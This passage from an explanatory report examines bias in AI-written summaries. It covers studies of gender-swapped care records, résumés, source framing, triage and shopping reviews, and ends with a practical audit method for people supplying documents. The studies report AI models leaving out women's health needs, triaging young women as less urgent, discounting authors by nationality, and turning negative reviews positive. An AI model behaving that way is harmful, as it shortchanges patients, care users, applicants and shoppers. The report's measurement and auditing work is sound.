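Anthropic's own test of Claude gave a much better result. In November 2025 the company published an even-handedness score of 94 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model than the one in the *Post*'s test. Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests that ask for the same task from opposite political sides, such as an argument for each party's health policy, and another model grades whether both get equally good help. The two results could both be true of the same model, because a model can write equally strong essays for and against gun control on request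 and still give only one side when asked its opinion. Anthropic also chose the test for its own product, which is a reason to want outsiders to run it.

The *Post*'s test is more like asking an AI an open research question for a report, while Anthropic's is more like asking it to make one side's case. Neither test measures how a model summarises a text it is given.

### When the two sides aren't equal

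Counting the answers that present both sides works reasonably well for the death penalty, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether the state should execute murderers. The same standard would be harmful for the question of whether vaccines cause autism, because giving both sides equal room would mislead the reader about the evidence.

Matching public opinion is no better a general rule. Santurkar and colleagues warn developers against using their measure of how closely models match human opinion as a target, since a model that matched some groups perfectly would reproduce racist views, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. The research on state media raises another problem, because where a government scripts the news, a model that faithfully reflected what people write online would partly reflect the scripts.

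Users' perceptions are an imperfect measure of an answer's slant, as the political economist Andrew Hall acknowledges in an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business. A reader may see bias in an accurate statement that favours the other party. Hall and coauthors found that people rated answers as less biased and better when the researchers had told the model to be neutral. Those answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often.

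A more defensible approach is to treat questions of fact and value differently within the same answer. A model asked about the road closure could report what studies found about shop sales, giving more weight to the stronger ones, and then set out what shopkeepers, cyclists and disabled residents each want and why. If the evidence showed that shops generally lose no trade, the factual part would favour the cyclists' case, but the answer should still include the shopkeepers' wish for parking outside their doors.

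## Does a model's training change how it summarises someone else's text?

A model that takes one side when it answers an open question might still summarise a text fairly, since the text supplies most of the content. To check whether training makes a difference, researchers use paired tests, in which they give a model two versions of a text that differ in one feature, such as the gender of the person described, and compare the summaries. Because the rest of the text is identical, any systematic difference comes from how the model responds to that feature, which it learned in training. Comparing a single summary with its source can't show this, because every summary leaves something out.

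### What a paired test can detect

On gender, a summariser treats people equally if, for every possible summary Y,

p(Y | X, woman) = p(Y | X, man)

where X is everything in the text apart from gender. This standard is called counterfactual fairness. Nobody can observe the same patient as both a man and a woman, but a researcher can show a model both versions of a case, as *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out. A difference then shows that the changed feature had an effect, though not why the model responded to it.

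In a paired test, the text must still make sense after the swap. An early test of summarisers, *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (2023), replaced Joe Biden's name with Donald Trump's in news articles. The summaries from four models changed substantially, most of all when the article was mainly about the politician. But a true article about Biden can become false or baffling when the name is changed to Trump's, so some of the change may be a reasonable reaction to an odd text.

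Another problem is that a model can summarise the same text differently by chance, so researchers need many pairs, or repeated runs on an unchanged text for comparison. A paired test also detects only unequal treatment, so a model that plays down pain in everybody's records will pass.

### Care records with the gender swapped

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, ran a paired test on real records from a London council, which social workers wrote between 2010 and 2020 to describe older people's needs. Rickman kept texts of 200 to 500 words and removed those that would make no sense if the person's gender were changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Meta's Llama 3 then rewrote each text with the gender swapped, and software checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and the same word counts. That left records of 617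 people, with an average age of 82.

Four models summarised both versions at six length limits: Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both from 2024, and two older models from 2019, T5 and BART. This produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (The university's press release, LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives 29,616 as the number of pairs.)

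In one pair of summaries, Gemma described an 84-year-old man who lived alone and had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same notes were about a woman, it wrote: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." Both could be accurate, but a manager who read the first would probably send help sooner.

Rickman compared the summaries' sentiment, their themes and their individual words. For each word, a regression estimated the effect of gender after allowing for the length limit and the particular record:

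log(expected count) = β₀ + β₁ × male + length effect + record effect

Here "male" is 1 for a man's summary and 0 for a woman's. In Gemma's summaries, β₁ for "unable" was 0.30, so the word appeared e^0.30, or about 1.35, times as often for men. Testing thousands of words will turn up some differences by chance, so Rickman counted a word only if it passed both this test and a separate test on the totals, with a correction for the number of words tested.

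| Terms in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| All mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects how Gemma often opened a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man. In a short summary, describing the document leaves less room for details, which may explain some of the missing health terms. In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, which the woman's summary reduced to "health complications".

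Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any of these measures. It used 13,696 physical health terms for women and 13,618 for men, and no single word's use differed significantly between them. The two older models fell in between. For example, BART wrote in one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but did not include this in the man's summary.

Gemma's bias came from omission and wording, and hardly at all from invention. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, where a term in the summary was absent from the corresponding record. Of these, 11 were about women and seven about men. A grounding check for these terms would therefore have passed nearly all of the summaries.

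The average differences are modest, with about 5 per cent more physical health terms and 8 per cent more mental health terms for men. The test on themes probably overstates their statistical significance, because it treats every word as independent even though each model wrote six summaries from each record. The word regression handles this better, and about 400 artificial case notes produced the same contrast between Gemma and Llama 3. The sentiment scores are weaker evidence because the two programs' scores barely correlated, although both programs rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive, by 0.007 and 0.042 on scales from 0 to 1.

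Small differences in wording matter in social care because people receive help according to how much they seem to need. LSE reports that more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, and that it is unclear which models they use. An in-person visit should correct some false impressions, though Rickman doubts it would correct them all. The study didn't test whether social workers who read the summaries made different decisions.

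### Later models and other kinds of text

Google said its teams would examine the findings, according to Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*, and pointed out that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was already out. The magazine adds that Google has never suggested using Gemma for medical purposes. Results from the first generation don't show whether current versions have the same bias, and no published study seems to have repeated the test on them.

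The closest later evidence comes from summaries of résumés in which researchers changed the applicant's name. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on measures such as how positive and readable their summaries were. Changing the name from one typical of white Americans to one typical of Black Americans, or the reverse, produced a significant difference in up to 20 per cent of the statistical tests. Changing the gender did so in 3 per cent or less. Some versions also listed different clubs, awards and voluntary work, so part of the racial difference may accurately reflect what the résumés said.

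A much larger test found even less bias on average. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million summaries of artificial résumés under names associated with eight combinations of race and gender. The first three sentences of each summary had to report the applicant's experience, and the fourth had to assess how well it suited a job. To separate the effect of names from chance, Nghiem and colleagues compared two kinds of overlap:

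Δ = (word overlap between summaries under different names) − (word overlap between two runs under the same name)

If names had no effect, Δ would be about zero. It was slightly negative for all four models, so changing the name changed the wording a little more than a rerun did. Average length differed by less than one word between groups, and average sentiment by no more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The factual sentences stayed largely the same. In a small share of cases the assessments varied a good deal, though without consistently favouring any group. An applicant could still lose an interview because of a changed assessment, and an audit of group averages would not detect it.

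One of the four models was a slightly larger Gemma than the one Rickman used, which makes the near-zero averages somewhat reassuring. But the models were instructed to refer to each applicant as "they" and to avoid sensitive attributes, and a council's software may not include such instructions. All four models also date from 2024.

### The name attached to a text

Models also react to who supposedly wrote a text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare and Taiwan. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral wrote the statements. Each of the four models then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and the others named one, such as "a person",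 "a person from China" or another AI model.

This is a test of judgement and not of summarising, since the models gave scores and reasons but condensed nothing.

When no author was stated, average agreement was above 90 per cent for every combination of writer and rater. When the author was given as "a person from China", agreement fell for all four models. On politics and international relations, it fell by about 24 percentage points for DeepSeek, 14 for Grok, 5 for Mistral and 3 for o3-mini, though Mistral's drop wasn't statistically significant. The figures come from the May 2025 preprint, which *Science Advances* later published in revised form.

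DeepSeek, a Chinese model, marked down Chinese authors the most, and its explanations suggest a reason. Its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85 per cent when the author was described as "a person" to 0 per cent when the author was described as Chinese, on the grounds that a Chinese person should accept the One-China principle. Grok's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare similarly fell from 95 to 0 per cent when the author was described as American. Germani and Spitale argue that the ratings reflected an assumption that authors share their government's position. Hostility towards a nationality explains the pattern less well, because DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about Gaza when the author was described as Chinese.

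A summariser with the same expectations could introduce a surprising view with "claims" instead of "says", or leave it out as untypical. Park and Kim's test with news outlets' names, which did use summaries, makes some effect plausible. But the agreement scores don't measure the size of that effect, because a model can reject an argument and still report it correctly.

### When the supplied text wins

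A model given only a headline, without the article, has to guess most of the story. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tests how far additional text reduces the effect of framing. Zhou and Zhang wrote several headlines for each of 60 events, half of them real, and asked four recent Chinese models, including a version of DeepSeek V4, to rate each event's severity from 1 to 5. Emotional headlines raised the ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points compared with a plain headline, and positive ones lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52.

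When the models also received the article, the distortion shrank by 54 to 80 per cent, depending on the model. These results are also ratings, not summaries. The emotional headlines also contained approximate numbers, so emotion alone may not explain the shift. The published averages have no margins of error. Still, the result supports giving a summariser whole documents instead of headlines or search extracts.

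The same reasoning helps to explain when learned knowledge affects a summary. Suppose a model is choosing between "unable to" and "needs help to". In a simplified picture, the record and the person's gender each add to the log-odds, the logarithm of how many times likelier the first phrase is than the second:

log-odds = a (from the record) + b (from gender)

Let b be 0.3 for a man and 0 for a woman. If the record fits both phrases equally well, a is 0, and the chance of "unable to" is 57 per cent for the man and 50 per cent for the woman. If it's clear from the record that the person can't do something, a might be 6, and both chances are above 99.7 per cent. Real models don't combine cues this neatly, but the example fits what Rickman, and Nghiem and colleagues, found. Explicit facts mostly stayed the same, while emphasis and assessment, which the source text leaves open, varied with gender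 or name.

Learned knowledge has most room when a task asks for a conclusion that the text doesn't contain. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three newer models the same symptoms, including a persistent headache and blurred vision, and changed only the patient's age and gender. The models sent young patients to the emergency room at very different rates:

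| Model | Young women | Young men |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The models tended to diagnose the women with a pressure disorder that mostly affects women of childbearing age, and to consider a tumour or other mass in the men. This difference disappeared at age 65, when the disorder is less likely. So the models drew on real medical statistics, which can be useful in a diagnosis, but they also treated the women's symptoms as less urgent despite rating them about as severe as the men's. Wong tested only one set of symptoms. In a triage audit of five commercial models, cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9 and 43.8 per cent of the models' decisions.

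If a user asks for a summary that ends with "the main risk is" or "the priority should be", the model has to draw the same kind of conclusion. A user who wants only what the record contains is safer not asking for one.

There is less evidence that learned knowledge overrides what a text plainly says, as *Task Matters* would suggest for summaries. In the browser audit, only 2.5 per cent of summary sentences contradicted the article. Some of those were ordinary misreadings, so overriding was probably rarer. The risk is probably higher for texts that depart from a famous original, such as a revised edition of a classic novel, because the model's strong memory of the original can conflict with the new text.

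### Training compared with the source

Rickman's test shows that training changed how at least one model summarises text. Gemma and Llama 3 summarised the same records, and only Gemma's summaries changed with gender. The two models differ in design as well as in training data and later tuning, so the comparison can't identify which stage of Gemma's development produced the bias. Feng and colleagues trained copies of one model on different partisan texts, and a similar experiment that tested summaries could identify the stage responsible.

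In the browser audit, three products summarised the same articles, which allows a rough comparison between the effect of the source's slant and the effect of the browser. About 5 per cent of neutral articles got a slanted summary, while about 70 per cent of slanted articles got a summary at least as slanted as the original, so the article made a difference of some 65 percentage points. Changing the browser made a difference of at most 13 points for left-leaning articles and 34 for right-leaning ones. The source therefore mattered about five times as much as the browser for left-leaning articles and nearly twice as much for right-leaning ones. The differences between browsers may reflect hidden instructions as well as training.

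Those ratios apply to short news articles and a left-right scale. There is no comparable figure for care records, because nobody has measured how much the social workers' own views of men and women had already influenced the notes. The evidence on state media also does not show whether training changes how a model summarises a text, because Waight and colleagues compared answers to questions in different languages, not summaries of the same article.

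The other large unknown is how the length of the source text affects bias. Rickman's texts had at most 500 words, while a real care file can cover decades. Rickman sees no compelling reason to expect more gendered language in summaries of longer files. But Gemma's bias was largely in what it left out, and a model leaves out far more when it reduces hundreds of pages to one.

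## Do readers notice a slanted summary, and does it sway them?

Rickman's study of care records compared the summaries but did not measure the decisions of people who read them. A few experiments on other topics have measured what people think or choose after reading. The effects range from slight to large, depending mostly on how much the text differs from what readers would otherwise have seen.

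### Accurate history, small shifts in opinion

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave accounts of two historical events to 1,912 people chosen to resemble the US population. The events were the Seattle general strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and a 1968 campaign by student groups that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

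Each participant read either Wikipedia's accounts or one of three versions by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it political opinions drawn from survey data. All the AI accounts were factually accurate and differed only in framing.

After each account, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them over the two events.

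| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | 0.11 more conservative |

All three differences are statistically significant but small. A shift of 0.10 would result if one reader in ten moved one step along the scale and the other nine did not move. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random reader of the default account would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54 per cent of the time, and a random reader of the liberal account would be about 58 per cent of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

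The liberal account moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, from 0.18 to 0.21. The conservative account had a clear effect only on conservatives, whom it moved by 0.17. One explanation Shu and colleagues offer is that GPT-4o writes a liberal framing more convincingly because it matches the model's own lean. If so, the difference comes from the texts rather than from conservatives being easier to persuade.

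The default account matters most for ordinary use, because nobody had asked for a slant, but the evidence that it swayed readers is the weakest. When the researchers split the readers by ideology, its effect no longer differed significantly from Wikipedia's in any group, and a further statistical check moderately supported there being no effect. The overall result may still be right, because small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups. It shows only that the two sources left readers with slightly different opinions, and Wikipedia may itself have been slanted. Participants answered straight after reading, so nobody knows whether the shift lasted.

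A stronger slant can apparently sway people even when it goes against their own party. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), participants used models with a deliberate partisan bias, and their opinions and decisions tended to shift towards that bias even when they supported the opposing party. Those who knew more about AI shifted somewhat less, though the correlation was weak.

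### When a summary improves on the review

The largest effect on readers comes from shopping. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, the published version of the study by Alessa and colleagues, tested six models from five families on 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o mini labelled every source and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers used two measures:

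- Framing change = the share of summaries whose label differed from the source's
- Primacy bias = the share of summaries that were closer in meaning to the first third of the source than to the middle third, by more than 0.05 on a similarity scale

| Model | Framing change, reviews | Framing change, interviews | Primacy bias, reviews | Primacy bias, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
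| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |

Averaged over all the models and both kinds of text, 26.42 per cent of summaries changed the sentiment and 10.12 per cent favoured the opening of the text. For reviews alone, the average framing change was about 22 per cent. An earlier version of the paper had lower overall averages because it didn't include Qwen and Gemma.

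Labelling errors probably inflate these figures. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o mini's label matched the customer's star rating 92 per cent of the time. If it made errors at that rate independently on reviews and summaries, about 15 per cent of pairs would falsely appear to change sentiment (1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.15). The errors are probably not independent, since reviews that are hard to label tend to have summaries that are too. Still, labelling errors could explain much of the Llama models' results on reviews, which are low, but not much of the higher results for Gemma and Qwen.

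The researchers recruited 70 people online to test whether reframing affects decisions. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports that participants chose between two makers of a household product, such as a kettle or a video doorbell. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that they picked the product 83.7 per cent of the time after reading an AI summary and 52.3 per cent of the time after reading the original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5 per cent more.

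The paper's abstract describes people as "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is about 31 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 60 per cent.

The researchers deliberately chose summaries that strongly reframed the original, so this effect doesn't apply to ordinary summaries. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* says they looked for extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In their replies to the paper's peer reviewers, they confirm that every summary in the test had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

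Such summaries were rare. The researchers published the direction of every change for the four models in the earlier version of the paper, and only about 4 per cent of review summaries became positive when the review wasn't. If each one raised the chance of a purchase by 31 percentage points, the average increase over all summaries would be a little over one point. Even that may be too high, because the most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6 to 7 per cent of summaries from the Llama models and GPT-3.5 and 21 per cent of those from Phi-3. The published breakdown for reviews doesn't support the claim, common in news coverage of the study, that the models lean positive.

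The summaries were also shorter and tidier than the reviews, and some people may have preferred them for that reason rather than for their tone. The experiment could have separated the two causes by including a third group that read summaries in the original tone.

Another objection, from one of the paper's reviewers, was that nobody had compared the models with human summarisers, who also change the tone of what they condense. The researchers accept that their study can't show which is worse, but argue that this matters less in practice because no company would pay people to summarise millions of reviews. That is a fair reason to measure the models alone, but a shop deciding whether to show summaries at all would still want to know how they compare with a list of the most helpful reviews.

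Despite these limits, the result is good evidence that shoppers who read only a summary tend to act on its tone. They had no reason to suspect that the reviewer had been unhappy.

### Do people think AI is neutral?

Many people see AI summaries without going to a chatbot. About 60 per cent of Americans say they read the ones in search results, and another 10 per cent aren't sure whether they have. These figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, as cited in Voitl and Roth's *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (2026).

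*Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 53 regular chatbot users who follow the news, 27 in the United States and 26 in India. It was written for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research centre. Some interviewees worried about bias in chatbots, and others thought chatbots less biased than the news media. One American said that chatbots "don't have an opinion". Many of the Indian interviewees used chatbots to avoid biased news outlets, although the models had learned largely from those outlets. Only one of the 53 asked how much weight a chatbot gave to each of its sources.

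Voitl and Roth cite these interviews as evidence that many users regard chatbots as neutral, but CNTI's report describes the interviewees as divided. It also warns against using the 53 interviewees to judge how common any view is.

Americans notice a political slant in AI answers when researchers ask them to look for one. In the study by Hall and coauthors, 10,007 people compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning towards Democratic views. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. The perception varied by topic, and Stanford Graduate School of Business says that people saw this slant in nearly all the models on 18 of the 30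 questions.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The raters saw two answers and were told to judge the slant, while someone who asks a chatbot about a strike sees one answer and is usually thinking about the strike.

Survey respondents were more sceptical than the interviewees. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), only 20 per cent of people across dozens of countries trusted news from chatbots. The share was 44 per cent among people who used chatbots and 17 per cent among those who didn't. Using chatbots may build trust in them, or people who already trust them may be more likely to use them.

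Readers can trust a summary to be accurate without believing it is neutral. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,153 US adults in August 2025, about half of those who got news from chatbots said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate. Only 24 per cent said they found it easy to tell what was true. Neither question was about whether the news was one-sided.

### Why an omission is so hard to notice

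A careful reader can question a loaded word, but an omission leaves nothing to question. Suppose a councillor reads that 30 of the 100 letters support the road closure, and wonders whether any of the supporters set conditions. Bayes' rule gives the effect of reading that sentence:

odds of conditions after reading = odds before reading × p(sentence | conditions) / p(sentence | no conditions)

If the summariser would write the same sentence for either pile of letters, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. Reading the summary carefully won't help, because the difference between the two piles isn't in it.

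A summariser with a good record can mislead the councillor more when it does leave something out. Suppose it reports conditions four times in five when there are any, and never invents them. A summary without conditions is then a fifth as likely when there are conditions as when there are none, so a councillor who started with even odds should now put the chance of conditions at one in six. That estimate is right on average, but this time the summariser has dropped the disabled residents' conditions, and the councillor is more confident than before that there are none.

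Knowing the subject from other sources helps readers notice problems in a summary. Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues watched interviewees use chatbots, and several noticed that an answer was out of date or incomplete. One had recently received last year's football schedule, and another saw that every linked article was about two years old. Each noticed because they already knew the subject well. But people usually ask for summaries of subjects they don't know well.

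The interviewees mostly checked an answer when it contradicted what they believed or when a mistake would be costly, as with legal rights. A slant that matches the reader's views will therefore often go unchecked. They most often checked by asking a second chatbot, which can expose an omission but is less useful when both chatbots draw on the same sources.

Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025), in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, had people evaluate AI-assisted journalism. They found that its measured tone could leave relevant voices less well represented and make misinformation more convincing, particularly on human rights. This supports the earlier concern that softening a partisan article removes a warning sign. An automated bias detector missed some of the patterns that the human evaluators found.

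### What links and labels change

Links to sources let readers check a summary, but they can also make checking seem unnecessary. Most of CNTI's interviewees took linked sources as proof that an answer was accurate. They judged the answer by the names of the outlets and rarely opened the pages. One American saw no need to, since "you can always double check if you want to".

The Reuters Institute's survey suggests that people click more often than this. Across 27 countries, 9 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4 per cent of all respondents, or a little under half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original news source. People tend to overstate habits they think well of, and the Reuters Institute warns that its figures may not match what they do. Chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say that they clicked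 to verify a story or learn about its source.

Reading the linked articles can reveal what a summary leaves out. One Indian interviewee regularly read them in full, compared them with ChatGPT's summary and sometimes found information missing. Outlet names help less when a partisan site poses as a local newspaper, because NewsGuard found that chatbots almost never disclose this.

There is less evidence on labels that tell readers an AI wrote the summary. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes a nine-month field experiment on an Asian car-sales website. The researchers varied the label on a summary of customer reviews and whether the summary included both positive and negative points. They consider disclosure a commercial risk, as the title indicates. An experiment on sales can't show whether a label helps buyers figure out what a summary omits, and a label alone gives them no new information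 about the reviews.

Links have a similar limit when the AI has chosen its own sources, since they lead only to pages that it opened.

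## How can the person supplying the material predict a one-sided report?

A councillor who reads only a summary can't tell which letters never arrived. The officer who collects the letters can find out before running the summariser, with a spreadsheet and no technical training:

1. List everyone the decision affects.
2. Record who wrote each document, when and for what purpose.
3. Count each party's documents and words, and mark near-duplicates.
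4. Name the parties with no document.
5. Decide how the report should weight the different views.
6. Run the summariser several times, then change one thing about the input and compare the results.

Most of these steps have a precedent in medical research, data science or broadcasting. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on AI summarisers, so it is best treated as a low-effort way to find likely problems.

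### List the parties before opening the letters

An officer who reads the letters first will tend to list the people who wrote them. The officer should instead start from the decision and list who uses the road, who lives or works on it, and who would have to go another way. A bus map is enough to identify bus passengers as a group for the list. A full list would also include delivery drivers and ambulance crews, but four parties are enough to show the method.

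Medical researchers take a similar precaution in a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question. Before they search, they write a protocol that states what they will look for and which studies they will accept. *Diagnostic value of cystatin C in acute kidney injury*, a review of a test for kidney damage, has a protocol that was registered publicly in advance, so outsiders can check whether the researchers changed their criteria after seeing the studies. An officer can get much of the same protection by emailing the list of parties to a colleague before opening the letters.

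### Record what each document is

Every electronic component comes with a datasheet that describes what it does and where it fails. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for data used to train and test AI. The people who build a dataset would state why they made it, who paid for it, whether it is a sample of something larger and, if so, whether the sample is representative. They would also describe missing information, redundancies and the groups of people in the data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) still recommends the practice and links describing a dataset's contents to judging how complete and representative it is.

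In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed something similar for collections of text. The current guide, *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021), covers who the speakers are and why the collectors chose these texts. Under the guide, collectors should also say explicitly when they don't know something, so an officer who can't tell whether a letter came from a shopkeeper should write "unknown" rather than guess.

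A table for a pile of letters needs only a few columns: author, party, date, purpose and word count. Dates can matter a great deal when a plan changes. If the council added a loading bay to its plan in March, letters from February object to an earlier version, and a summariser can't detect this if the officer pasted in the letters without their dates. The purpose column separates a resident's own account from a text that a campaign wrote for people to sign.

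Gebru and colleagues advise against automating datasheets, because the work is meant to make people think about what they have collected. The same reason applies to having an AI fill in the table. The officer could still write a list first and then ask a chatbot to suggest parties it leaves out.

### Count the letters, the words and the copies

Suppose that fifty of the seventy shopkeepers signed the same 200-word letter from a traders' association, and the other twenty wrote 300 words each. The twenty cyclists wrote 150 words each and the ten disabled residents 100 words each. The officer's table would look like this:

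| Party | Letters | Words | Different texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeepers | 70 (70%) | 16,000 (80%) | 21 (41%) |
| Cyclists | 20 (20%) | 3,000 (15%) | 20 (39%) |
| Disabled residents | 10 (10%) | 1,000 (5%) | 10 (20%) |
| Bus passengers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 20,000 | 51 |

The officer can now write down a prediction. The summary will probably open with the shopkeepers' objections, which fill four-fifths of the text. The disabled residents' conditions are the point most likely to be left out, since they take up at most one word in twenty. Bus passengers won't appear.

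The officer can supply the text of the letter once, with a note that fifty people signed copies of it. Deleting 49 copies without a note would hide how many shopkeepers object, and leaving them all in would give the summariser the same argument fifty times. Removing duplicates from a medical review doesn't hide how many people hold a view, because each duplicate is the same study listed twice. The kidney review's team removed duplicates with software, and then two people compared the titles, authors and years of any that might remain. *PRISMA-S*, a standard for reporting the searches in systematic reviews, has researchers state how they removed duplicates and how many records were left.

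### The party with no letters

An instruction to be balanced can change how much room each letter gets, but it can't help a party that sent none. Suppose party k sent nₖ letters, and the instruction gives each of them a weight wₖ. If the summariser followed the instruction perfectly, the party's share of the summary would be

share of party k = (wₖ × nₖ) / Σⱼ (wⱼ × nⱼ)

where Σⱼ means a sum over all the parties. With equal weights, the disabled residents get 10 per cent. If each of their letters counts ten times, they get 100/190, or 53 per cent. Bus passengers get nothing at any weight, because their number of letters is zero. Told to give all four parties a quarter of the page, the summariser could only report that no passenger wrote, or make something up.

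The council has to ask the passengers. UK broadcasters have a similar duty under Ofcom's *Section seven* (2021), the fairness section of the regulator's code. Before showing a factual programme, they should take reasonable care to check that they have invited contributions from anyone whose omission could be unfair to a person or organisation. If someone declines to appear, the programme should make that clear. If it presents the views of someone who isn't taking part, it must do so fairly.

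For the council, this could mean writing to the bus users' group and putting up notices at the stops, with a deadline for replies. If nobody replies, the report can record whom the council asked and that no passenger responded. It could also give the number of people who travel along the road by bus, so that councillors know how large the missing group is. A reply from the users' group would be useful, though its members may differ from other passengers.

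### Choose the weighting before seeing a draft

The officer also has to decide whether the report should weight views by number, equally or by strength of evidence, and the right choice depends on the question. Weighting by number works for finding out what the people who wrote in want, and equal weighting works for finding problems the design has to solve. If the question is whether shops will lose trade, one careful survey of sales before and after a similar closure should outweigh seventy predictions.

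Writing the choice down first stops anyone from trying all three and keeping the version they like. If nobody chooses, the result will depend on the amount of material and the model's tendencies. People can also make the choice without noticing. When the UK government used its tool Consult for the review of the water industry, the team also read the stakeholders' responses in detail by hand. That was probably sensible, since such responses can be long and technical, but it gave those respondents a closer reading than the rest.

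The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes guidance that recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" over exact percentages, because respondents choose whether to take part.

### Three checks on the output

The checks need a baseline, because a summariser can produce different summaries from the same input. The officer should run the unchanged letters through the summariser five times and note which parties, objections and conditions each summary mentions, and which comes first. The officer should then make one change at a time and run the summariser five more times for each. The instructions should stay identical throughout, because the Department for Transport found its tool sensitive to even minor changes in them.

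The person supplying the material can **reorder the documents**, putting the disabled residents' letters first and the shopkeepers' last. If the residents' conditions now appear in every summary and hardly ever did before, the original order was causing the summaries to omit them.

**Removing one party's documents** and generating the summary again can show whether they affected it. Medical researchers often do a similar "leave-one-out" analysis, recalculating a review's result without each study in turn to see whether it depends on any one of them. *Effects of Multicomponent Digital Health Interventions on Multidimensional Physical Activity*, a review of randomised trials, includes one. With letters, the worrying result may be no change, because a summary that reads the same without the cyclists' twenty letters probably wasn't using them.

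The person supplying the material can swap a name or gender, for example by changing "Mrs" to "Mr" and the matching pronouns in several letters, and leave everything else alone. The letters must still make sense afterwards, as in the paired tests that researchers use.

A difference between summaries matters if it could change the decision. Examples are a condition or party that appears in only some of the summaries, a different opening finding, or a shopkeeper who "says" something in one version and "claims" it in another. Rewording that leaves the point unchanged doesn't matter. It helps to decide which differences count before comparing, since anyone who reads twenty summaries closely will find some.

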